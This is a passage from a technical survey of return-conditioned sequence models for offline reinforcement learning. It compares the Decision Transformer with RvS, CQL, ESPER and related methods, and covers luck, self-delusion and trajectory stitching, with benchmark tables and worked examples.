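| Two-layer network with return label | 3.8 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 100.0 | 54.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 3.9 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 100.8 | 57.0 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 2.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 104.3 | 56.2 |
| Cloning everything | 2.9 | 26.9 | 56.9 | 71.7 | 39.6 |
| CQL, rerun | 10.1 | 77.1 | 65.5 | 99.1 | 63.0 |

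The first three methods are within 2.3 points of one another overall. On these tasks, nearly all the improvement over plain cloning comes from separating good episodes from bad ones, which either a label or a filter can do. In 2019, Kumar, Peng and Levine reported much weaker results with a similar design. Emmons and colleagues attribute the difference to network size and regularisation (techniques that stop a network from memorising its data).

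The choice of label mattered much more than the choice of network. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The two-layer network averaged 25.6 with a return label and 53.5 with the goal's location as the label. The Decision Transformer, which uses returns, averaged 19.8. In a set of kitchen tasks for a robot arm, the same change of label raised the average from 1.0 to 54.0. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a location helps the network generalise across space. Unlike a return label, a location label requires the operator to know what the reward is for.

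None of these tasks uses images. On Atari, the Decision Transformer did much worse when Chen and colleagues limited it to one step of context, so the RvS result doesn't show that a transformer is unnecessary for games.

### Learning from random behaviour

Some writers treat the Decision Transformer as the strongest counterexample to the idea that an imitator can be no better than its demonstrators. They point out that it learned from random trajectories and still matched the best offline methods. The best evidence for this is Chen and colleagues' experiment on Key-to-Door, a small grid world with a key in the first room, nothing in the second and a door in the third. The agent earns a reward for reaching the door only if it has picked up the key. The training episodes consist of random actions.

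| Training episodes | Decision Transformer | Cloning successes only | Cloning everything | CQL | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

With 10,000 episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded about 30 times as often as the policy that produced its data. Cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well, and there were about 310 of them if random actions succeed 3.1% of the time. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that a model that conditions on outcomes can do far better than its demonstrator's average. It can't show whether the model would beat the best recorded episodes, because a success already earns the maximum return.

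Decision Transformer does not get state-of-the-art results from random data in general. Chen and colleagues' locomotion experiments left out D4RL's random datasets. Their medium-replay data include a lot of poor behaviour, but it came from an agent that was learning the task. When Emmons and colleagues ran the published code on random locomotion data, it scored 3.9 on a scale where an expert scores 100. CQL also did poorly, but its score of 10.1 was more than twice as high. A random walk through three small rooms sometimes picks up the key and ends at the door, but random forces on a robot's joints practically never produce running, so the locomotion data contain no high returns to select. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the method is "fundamentally limited by the quality of the best trajectories in the dataset".

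A more careful argument is that the limit depends on everything the trajectories together imply about the world, not on the best single trajectory. The shortest-path experiment gives this some support, since some of its paths combined pieces of different random walks. But that result relied on choosing a new target at every node, which the benchmark version does not do.

### Outplaying the training data without a label

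Chess provides a cleaner case of a model that outperforms its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of online games. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating and received no ratings or rewards. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500.

They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program samples from a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options, and near 0 the program almost always picks the most likely one.

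For example, suppose three players face the same three positions, and each player blunders in a different one and finds the right move in the other two. A model that has learned their play perfectly gives the right move a probability of two thirds in each position, so sampling at a temperature of 1 does no better than the players. Always taking the most likely move is in effect a majority vote among the players, and it gets all three positions right.

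Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best demonstrator if each recorded move comes from a demonstrator picked at random, because the model reproduces the average of their policies and its expected reward is the average of theirs. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

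The vote helps only when different players make different mistakes. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, and the team found less variety in the moves of its training games. They claim only that the method removes errors and offer no evidence that it finds ideas a human expert couldn't.

A low temperature therefore selects the most common actions, while a return label selects actions that preceded a particular result. At the junction in the first example, 80 of the 100 episodes went left, so a model sampled at a low temperature without a label would always go left. The average return would fall from the behaviour policy's 3.3 to 2.75. In Key-to-Door, the actions are random, so there is no majority choice to select. But if the majority is usually right, as it was in these chess games, a low temperature can produce better play than any single demonstrator's without any record of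 reward.

### Requested and achieved returns

In theory, an ideal model delivers what the operator asks for if the world is predictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, when each label equals the previous label minus the reward earned,

requested return − expected achieved return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is a limit on how often a move has an unusual result, α is the smallest share, across starting states, of recorded episodes with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. In a deterministic world, ε is 0 and the shortfall disappears. A second bound, for models trained on finite data, also grows with 1/α. Operators usually want the highest returns, which tend to be the rarest in the data, so the guarantee tends to be weakest for the returns they want.

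Real models often miss the requested return even in deterministic tasks. Emmons and colleagues tested their network on Walker2d medium-expert data, half of which comes from a medium policy and half from an expert. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. Whatever return they requested, the network performed at either the medium or the expert level. This is roughly what the reweighting formula predicts, since the data contains almost no episodes of intermediate quality.

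Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found a second cause inside the network. They trained a Decision Transformer to control a simulated four-legged robot and measured the model's attention weights. The first layer put most of its weight on states and very little on returns. During episodes, the return-to-go fell well below zero, which means the robot earned far more than the operator asked for.

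Their redesign adds an attention step that covers only the returns, and it rescales each state and action vector according to the return at the same step. To test it, they asked for seven evenly spaced returns between the low and high ends of each dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average error over twelve locomotion datasets fell from 19.5 to 10.8. A policy that always earned 50, whatever return was requested, would have an error of 28.6. The original Decision Transformer had a higher error than that on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah (36.9) and the four-legged robot (37.3).

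The redesign barely helped on HalfCheetah medium, where the error was still 36.3. Medium data come from one policy, and its returns may contain little information about which of its actions were better. If every action is about equally likely to precede a given return, the weights in the formula are all close to 1, and a network that ignores the label has learned the data correctly. On the medium-replay data for the four-legged robot, where quality varies widely, the same redesign cut the error from 23.2 to 3.5.

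Yang and Zhang add a value function to training, which supplies some of the missing information because it can rank individual actions even when the episodes have similar totals. Their model, Q-Align DT, reduced the error on HalfCheetah medium from 29.2 to 12.4. Unlike Tanaka and colleagues, they measured error over each task's full range of returns. The average error over nine datasets was 21.4 for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for Tanaka and colleagues' redesign and 9.0 for Q-Align DT. Two earlier hybrids that use a value function to push actions towards high returns had errors above 30, even though they scored well on the ordinary benchmark. They tend to steer towards a high return whatever the operator requests.

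Better control also made the label useful for a new task. Yang and Zhang asked models trained on ordinary HalfCheetah data to run at particular speeds. They chose the return to request by linear interpolation from the target speed. Q-Align DT averaged −142 and the Decision Transformer −765, where scores closer to 0 are better. A model trained specifically on the speed task and given short expert demonstrations as prompts averaged −39.

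### Requests above anything in the data

Chen and colleagues report that on Seaquest their model could earn more than the best episode in its dataset when asked to, and they describe it as "sometimes capable of extrapolation". The numbers are hard to interpret. They list a target of 1,450 as about five times the dataset's maximum, which puts the maximum near 290, yet a clone with no return label earned 969 points. The dataset may count reward on a different scale from the game's score. If the scales are the same, the clone also beat the best recorded episode by a wide margin, so beating it can't be attributed to the label.

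Tanaka and colleagues' results add to the doubt. For requests within the range of the Seaquest data, the Decision Transformer's average error was 42.5, again larger than the error from always earning the midpoint. On Qbert, the model did no better than plain behavior cloning when given a similarly high target.

A very high request has a clearer meaning in Q-Align DT, where Yang and Zhang prove that the policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible action, which real datasets don't. During training, they raise the labels used to update the value function. A large enough increase makes those updates approximate Q-learning restricted to actions found in the data. On HalfCheetah medium, larger increases generally improved the score but slightly worsened the match between requested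 and achieved returns. The improvement at the top of the range therefore comes from a value function trained by bootstrapping, as in conventional reinforcement learning.

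## Why high returns in the data can mislead the model

When a model is conditioned on a high return, it imitates the recorded episodes that ended well, some of which did so by chance. It can learn from them perfectly and still do badly, because repeating an action does not reproduce the luck that followed it. A related error arises when a model treats its own actions as evidence about facts it can't observe. A larger model or more data of the same kind will not remove either error, because both can occur even when the model predicts the data accurately.

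### A gamble that usually loses

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. A record of 1,000 episodes, half of them gambles, would look like this:

| Action | Return −1 | Return 1 | Return 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble | 450 | 0 | 50 | −0.4 |

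The best return in the record is 5, and all 50 episodes with that return were gambles. A perfect model asked for a return of 5 therefore always gambles and averages −0.4, while the behaviour policy, which chose at random, averaged 0.3. A million episodes would contain 50,000 wins instead of 50, but all of them would still be gambles. Filtered imitation has the same fault, since the top 5% of episodes are the winning gambles. As Rawat puts it, conditioning on a high return favours actions with a high upper tail, which need not have a high average.

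Asking for a return of 1 would solve this problem, but in some games no requested return works. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles with even odds. The large gamble gives 5 or −15, and the small one gives 1 or −6. The behaviour policy picks each of the three actions a third of the time.

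| Return requested | What a perfect model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | large gamble | −5 |
| 1 | safe action 2/3 of the time, small gamble 1/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | large gamble | −5 |

The small gamble sometimes pays exactly 1, so asking the model for a return of 1 selects some of those gambles as well as the sure payment. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game. Its average return was −0.02 with the most favourable target, while CQL learned to take the sure payment every time.

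### Labelling episodes with averages

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. The difficulty is to group episodes by what the agent did without also grouping them by how lucky it was. ESPER does this in three phases:

1. One network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. A second network tries to predict the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training rewards the first network for helping the second and for hurting the third.
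2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. An ordinary Decision Transformer trains on the episodes with those averages as labels.

In the first example, a cluster of only winning gambles would reveal how each gamble turned out, which would help the third network. Training therefore pushes the winning and losing gambles into one cluster, labeled −0.4. The safe episodes are labeled 1, which is now the highest label, so requesting 1 produces the safe action.

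Paster and colleagues prove that a model with unlimited data can reliably deliver a requested outcome z exactly when

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, z)

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, the label must contain no information about how chance events will turn out. The return of 5 fails this test because the gamble wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes with that label.

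They also tested two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data come from a near-perfect player, and half from a player that always drops its pieces in that column and wins only if the opponent fails to block. If the first player always won and the second won one game in five, a sixth of the recorded wins would come from the second player, and a model that copied its play would lose most of its games. The other game is a version of the sliding puzzle 2048 in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The highest possible average return is 1 in all three games.

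| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's 0.80 in Connect Four is doubtful because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2 there, and a small feedforward network with the same labels scored 0.24. On 2048, going from 5% of the recordings to all five million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer but brought ESPER closer to the requested returns, which confirms that data is not the bottleneck.

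In games like Connect Four, a lucky return often comes from playing a weak opponent. One earlier fix, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, labels each action with the return it would earn against the strongest possible opponent. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that these labels are accurate only if the game has no randomness. In a game with both dice and an opponent, the labels need to remove the effects of both lucky rolls and weak opponents.

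ESPER, however, needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds to actions, its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different clusters. It also labels clusters by average return, so different behaviors can get the same label. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right with the same average return, a model that blends the two may steer into the obstacle.

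### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, raise that last objection and avoid the problem by giving the policy the cluster-like label itself instead of its average return. Their label z is a vector that a network computes from the next 20 steps of a recorded episode. Training requires that

I(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and I(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

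Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another and is zero when it doesn't help at all. The rule therefore lets the label describe what the agent will do, but not which random reward or state will follow. Unlike ESPER, the method also covers randomness in the rewards. In practice, a penalty enforces the rule only approximately.

The operator can't write such a label by hand, because it has no obvious meaning. Instead, a program samples many candidate labels, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the label with the highest estimate. In one of the paper's examples, one action has a 1% chance of returning 100 and another always returns 10. The estimates for their labels are 1 and 10, so the program chooses the second label. These estimates come from fitting whole recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues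 prove that they equal the policy's true average returns if the rule holds exactly and the networks learn perfectly.

Dichotomy of Control helped most when the data were poor. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid on which it often slips sideways. With 30% random actions in the data, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. With 70% random actions, the Decision Transformer was barely better than behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. Dichotomy of Control also generally did better than the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their movements. However, it can't combine parts of different episodes.

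### How much luck the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the achieved return falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H², under three assumptions. *Near-determinism* means that moves rarely have unusual results, with ε as the limit on how often they do. *Return coverage* means that at least a share α of the recorded episodes from every starting state earned the requested return. *Consistency* means that the program subtracts each reward from the label.

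The bound also assumes unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1. The factor H² appears because something unusual can happen at any of the episode's H steps and lower the return by at most H, the largest possible return. The ratio ε/α is the frequency of unusual events divided by the frequency of the requested return. If the two frequencies are similar, luck may explain most of the recorded successes. The 2ε term accounts for unusual events while the policy is running.

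In the first gamble, ε is 0.1 because gambling gives a result other than the usual −1 10% of the time. A return of 5 occurs in 5% of the episodes, so α = 0.05 for a request for that return. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound on the shortfall is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1. The actual shortfall is 0.9. For a request for the safe return, α = 0.5, the bound is 0.4, and the actual shortfall is 0.

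A second result compares the learned policy with the best possible one. If the operator requests the right return, the learned policy falls short by at most ε(1/α + 3)H². In a fully deterministic world this bound is zero, so the model finds the best policy if some recorded episodes earned the best return and the operator knows what that return is.

**Without enough determinism**, a model can fail whatever return it is asked for. Suppose a good slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy plays the good one only 10% of the time. In 100 plays, the good machine pays on average 9 times out of 10 and the bad one 9 times out of 90. Since each machine produces half of the wins, a model asked for 1 plays each half of the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. Making the machines more predictable does not help if the policy also plays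 the good one less often. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the good machine played 1% of the time, the wins still split evenly. ε therefore has to be small compared with α. Yang and colleagues used this problem as a test, and Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average throughout.

Without return coverage, a model can need an impossible amount of data even in a deterministic world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the first move leads to one of two rooms. In the better room, one action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. In the worse room, one action gives 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses it half the time. A wrong choice in either room ends the rewards. A total of 3 takes three good choices in the better room, with a chance of 0.1³ = 0.001, or six in the worse room, with a chance of 0.5⁶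 ≈ 0.016. Requesting a total of 3 therefore favours the worse room by about 16 to 1. Only totals above half the number of steps favour the better room, and in a 20-step task they occur in fewer than one in ten billion episodes.

The same problem occurred with neural networks in a simulated navigation task. The data were random walks, and the reward was +1 per step in the goal region and −1 per step in a larger ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained in the goal region, so almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and no policy learned with return labels achieved one. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the labels worked well.

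**Without consistency**, the label stops matching the recordings. If an operator asked the corridor robot for a return of 7 and the program never updated the label, the robot would move from cell 2 to cell 1 and arrive with a label that no recorded visit to cell 1 has. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give no separate counterexample because a program can enforce consistency exactly by tracking past rewards, as the Decision Transformer's program does.

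Dynamic programming, the family of methods that use Bellman backups, needs different things:

| Requirement | Return conditioning | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly deterministic world | yes | no |
| Knowledge of the right return to request | yes | no |
| Whole episodes with that return | yes | no |
| Individual moves that the best policy would make | yes | yes |
| What the network must represent | the action probabilities for each label | the values, and the result of every Bellman backup on them |

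In the task with two rooms, a few hundred moves would show the reward for each action, and backups could then find the best actions. But the requirement in the last row is harder to check for dynamic programming, and its algorithms are often unstable in practice. Neither approach has a clear theoretical advantage in how quickly errors shrink with more data. The error bound for return conditioning shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. For the dynamic programming method that Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare, the bound shrinks with the square root in a version too slow to run and with the fifth root in a practical one.

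### Asking for success instead of a high score

Those results compare the model with the request or with the best possible policy. The slot-machine model did do better than the behaviour policy, averaging 0.5 instead of 0.18. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) helps explain this. It proves that if every episode either succeeds or fails, a policy that exactly matches the actions in successful episodes can't have a lower success rate than the behaviour policy, however random the world is.

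For a single choice, the relative improvement equals

(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

where the behaviour policy's probabilities weight the actions. For the slot machines, this is (0.24 / 0.18)² ≈ 1.78, which matches the rise from 0.18 to 0.5. The same formula shows when conditioning on success achieves almost nothing. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the success rate rises from 0.5 to only 0.50005, though always taking the better action would give 0.505.

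We can convert returns into successes and failures by rescaling each return to between 0 and 1 and marking the episode a success with that probability. This doesn't change which behavior has the highest average. In the first gamble, safe episodes succeed a third of the time and gambles a tenth of the time. A model asked for success plays safe 77% of the time and averages 0.68, up from 0.3. The harm in that example therefore came from asking for a return of 5, which is a poor substitute for asking for a high average.

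Practitioners still have a reason to set high thresholds. Russo considers 100 actions, of which 99 average 0.5 with results mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Under the faithful definition of success, conditioning on success raises the chance of choosing the reliable action from 1% to only 1.8%. A moderately high threshold does much better because the reliable action nearly always passes it. But if the threshold is too high, only the volatile actions pass, and the policy becomes worse than the data.

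### Actions as false evidence

In the gamble, the model treats a requested return as evidence that luck will be good. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar error about actions, called *self-delusion*.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, each arrangement equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the correct box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it also picks each one half the time, but it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real probability is one half.

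The expert's choice is an *observation*: it reveals where the prize is, because the prize's location caused the choice. The model's own choice is an *intervention*. Nothing about the boxes caused it, so it reveals nothing about them. Causal theory writes the second case as do(a). If θ stands for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happened next, the two updates are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

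P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action. Both still include the result of the action as evidence.

The error can grow over many steps. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time while the others pay 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to start with machine 3 and wins nothing. If the model counts both the choice and the loss as evidence, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the others gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. The correct update counts only the loss, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 8%.

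Each version had three runs of 20 plays. Two of the three runs with the first update settled on a wrong machine, while all three with the second moved towards the best one.

### Training on the model's own actions

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model act during training instead of the expert. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss is the cross-entropy for that action. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. The model also learns to predict how the environment responds to its own action. In the box game, the model would find a frog half the time, and its predicted probability of a prize would fall to one half.

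This needs an expert available throughout training, and recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2. In another recording, the expert opened box 2 and found a prize, but that was a different episode, in which the prize was there. A dataset with every possible sequence would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open question.

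*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested a version without an expert. A small transformer learned from players opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five changed, and the recorded players always knew the whole code. The model had no information about the five changing settings, but it still predicted that the lock would open. The team then had it play, marked its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on those games. The gap between its predictions and the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, as one would expect if the training corrected its predictions but could not supply the code.

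Douglas and colleagues found that the same kind of retraining also corrects a related error about future actions. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who started with one made a mistake later. A model asked to win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would never make those later mistakes, and it wins two thirds of its games. If it then trains on its own wins, it starts with a diamond half the time, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process approaches the best policy if the first policy gives every action some probability. When the model moved first in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised its average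 score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

### Nearly deterministic tasks and text

The standard benchmarks involve little luck, which helps explain why the Decision Transformer's early results did not reveal the problem. Simulated robots follow fixed physics, and Atari games are close to deterministic. When nothing is random, ESPER's ideal clustering puts every trajectory in its own cluster, so its labels become ordinary returns. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer averaged 62.7, and the entire difference came from HalfCheetah medium-expert. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will handle driving or conversation, where other people make the outcome uncertain.

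Text generation has deterministic transitions: when a language model generates a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token. Russo shows that this removes one drawback of learning from successful examples. The success rate of a model trained on successes differs from that of an exact copy by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction loss over a whole sequence and M measures how much more often some state occurs in successful recordings than under the exact copy. Luck can make M large, but for text M is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. This applies to a model writing on its own. If the text also depends on a user's replies or search results, chance can affect the outcome again.

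Self-delusion can occur even without randomness in the world if the writer knew something the text leaves out. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text already makes the hidden facts clear, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

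Training the model further on its own text can reduce this problem or make it worse, depending on whether anything checks the text. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding unchecked output to the training data only confirms the model's errors. The padlock model improved because its failures were labelled as failures. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training language models on human feedback may work partly in this way, although their experiments used only small games.

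## Going beyond the recorded trajectories

A return-conditioned model can miss the best behaviour even in a world without luck, because the best route may combine pieces of different episodes. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B. From A, moving right earns 5 and ends the episode, while moving left earns nothing and leads to state M. From M, going up earns 10 and going down earns 2. The recordings contain three routes:

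| Route | Return |
|---|---|
| A, right | 5 |
| A, left, M, down | 2 |
| B, M, up | 10 |

The best plan from A is to go left and then up, which no recorded episode does. Value learning finds this plan with Bellman backups. Q(M, up) becomes 10, and then Q(A, left) = 0 + max{10, 2} = 10, which is higher than the value of 5 for going right.

A model that conditions on returns is trained on data in which only returns of 5 and 2 follow A. The highest target return that the data support is 5, and conditioning on it makes the agent go right. A million more episodes of the same three kinds would not change this. Choosing a new target in every state, as in the shortest-path experiment, doesn't help either, because the agent goes right before it reaches M.

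A long context can make things worse. Suppose the operator asks for 10 anyway and the network happens to go left. At M the label is still 10. A model that receives only the current state and the label would go up, as B's episodes did. A model with a longer context also receives the earlier steps, which show that the episode began in A, and every recorded episode with that history went down. No recording combines this history with a label of 10, so the two inputs point to different actions. On Atari, a long context may have helped by identifying which policy was playing. Here, the same information biases the agent towards a policy that plays badly.

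### Why more data does not help

Researchers use "stitching" for several abilities of value learning: finding a rare good route by pooling pieces of many episodes, improving repeatedly on the behaviour policy, and connecting states that never occur in the same episode. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) study the last of these in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* and argue that it is a problem of generalisation.

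Their argument uses goals instead of returns. Suppose several policies produced the data and the recordings don't show which policy was acting. Cloning everything gives one policy that mixes them all, and an older theorem states that this clone visits each state as often as the original policies did on average. But the clone can connect states that no single policy connects. If one policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and another goes from state 3 to state 4, the clone will sometimes go from 2 to 4. Supervised training uses only pairs of a state and a goal from the same episode, so it never includes the pair (2, 4). The gap that Ghugare and colleagues define is

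success on pairs the clone could produce − success on pairs recorded together

The usual guarantees of supervised learning apply to test cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't extend to new combinations, however much data there is.

D4RL's maze tasks are supposed to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occur together in the training data. The AntMaze scores that Emmons and colleagues achieved with goal labels are therefore weak evidence of stitching. Ghugare and colleagues ran a stricter test by recording new data in the same mazes, with each data-collecting policy confined to its own region, and then testing the models on routes between regions. The Decision Transformer and the simpler RvS network both did poorly. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and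 extra layers made no difference.

Their remedy changes the goals in the training data. A program takes a recorded goal, finds a similar state in another episode, and substitutes a state that came later in that episode. In the example, the left move from A leads to M, and B's episodes also pass through M, so the program can label the left move with the place where B's episodes ended. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks, and across all their tests it raised success by up to 2.5 times. The method needs no value function, but it needs a measure of which states are close together. Two points on either side of a thin wall may look close even though the agent can't get from one to the other.

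### Putting learned values into the labels

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, correct the return labels instead. They train CQL on the recordings, then work backwards through each episode and set

R̂ₜ = rₜ + max(R̂ₜ₊₁, V(sₜ₊₁))

where V is CQL's estimate of a state's value. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels. In the poor episode from A, the recorded return-to-go at M is 2 but V(M) is 10, so the left move gets a label of 10. The down move keeps its label of 2. An operator can now request 10 in A and get the left move, although the model still has to cope with an unfamiliar history once it reaches M.

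CQL's estimates are meant to be lower bounds, so raising a label to match an estimate should only bring the label closer to the best achievable return. The table gives scores on three mazes where the only reward is at the goal.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning DT | Q-learning DT, discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
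| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL discounts later rewards, so its values are often lower than the undiscounted labels they should replace, in which case the program keeps the old labels. With the labels discounted too, the scores in the last column are close to or above CQL's. However, the team chose the discount separately for each maze and had access to the simulator for tuning.

A more direct test removed the best episodes from Hopper's medium-replay data. CQL then scored higher than the best remaining episode, but the Decision Transformer never did. The Q-learning DT beat the best remaining episode only after a large share of the good episodes had been removed.

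The method also inherits CQL's errors. On six locomotion datasets with all the reward at the end, the Decision Transformer averaged 50.8 and the Q-learning DT 43.0. The largest drop was on Walker2d medium-replay, from 51.6 to 29.6. Yamagata and colleagues found that CQL had overestimated the values of most states there. Making CQL's penalty 20 times as strong raised the score to 46.9, still below the Decision Transformer's.

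### Shortening the history

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) changes how much history the model receives at run time and leaves the labels unchanged. An extra estimator predicts the highest return that could follow each length of history, and a program keeps the length with the highest prediction. When the agent arrives at M from A, the estimator predicts 2 from the full history and 10 from M alone, so the program drops the earlier steps. When the agent arrives from B, the estimator predicts 10 in both cases, so the program can keep the history.

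This removes the conflict at M but doesn't help with the choice at A, where the recorded returns are still 5 and 2. It also discards information that some tasks need. In *Sequence Modeling is a Robust Contender for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found that contexts longer than one step did not help the Decision Transformer on D4RL, but its Atari scores were highest with 64 steps.

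### Training with a critic

A *critic* is a value function that guides the training of a policy. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fit one to the recorded returns by ordinary supervised learning. For each action it predicts a mean return μ and a spread σ. The Decision Transformer then trains on the loss

‖â − a‖² + α × w × ((R̂ − μ)/σ)²

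The first term trains the model to imitate the recorded action a. The second penalises a predicted action â if its expected return differs from the label R̂, and the weight w can make the penalty larger for a shortfall than for an excess. The imitation term matters because the critic may overestimate the return of actions missing from the data.

The critic predicts an action's average return, which accounts well for luck. On the two slot machines from the previous section, the method came close to the best possible average return. It also matched requested returns more closely than the original model did.

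On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the Critic-Guided DT averaged 82.4, compared with 77.7 for the team's own run of the Decision Transformer and 77.6 for CQL. About 70% of the gain over the Decision Transformer came from Hopper medium, where the score rose from 67.5 to 96.9. On two AntMaze datasets, the average rose from 58 to 71, while CQL scored 79.

Wang and colleagues present these results as progress on stitching, but the critic would not solve the example at the start of this section. Every recorded left move from A was followed by a return of 2, so the critic's estimate for that move is 2. The critic can usefully rank actions by how they turned out under the behaviour policy, but it cannot estimate how they would turn out under a better policy.

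All three repairs estimate values, so they abandon the original plan of doing without a value function. Only the Q-learning DT passes information from B's episodes back to A, which it does by bootstrapping in CQL. The Decision Transformer trained on the corrected labels still has fixed targets, but its results now depend on whether the bootstrapped estimates are right. The Critic-Guided DT avoids bootstrapping and its instability, but gives up most of the ability to combine episodes.

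### Which method suits which data

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning on D4RL and on Robomimic, a collection of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The D4RL figures below are averages over the nine locomotion datasets. The Robomimic figures are success rates, averaged over two tasks for machine-generated data and three for human data.

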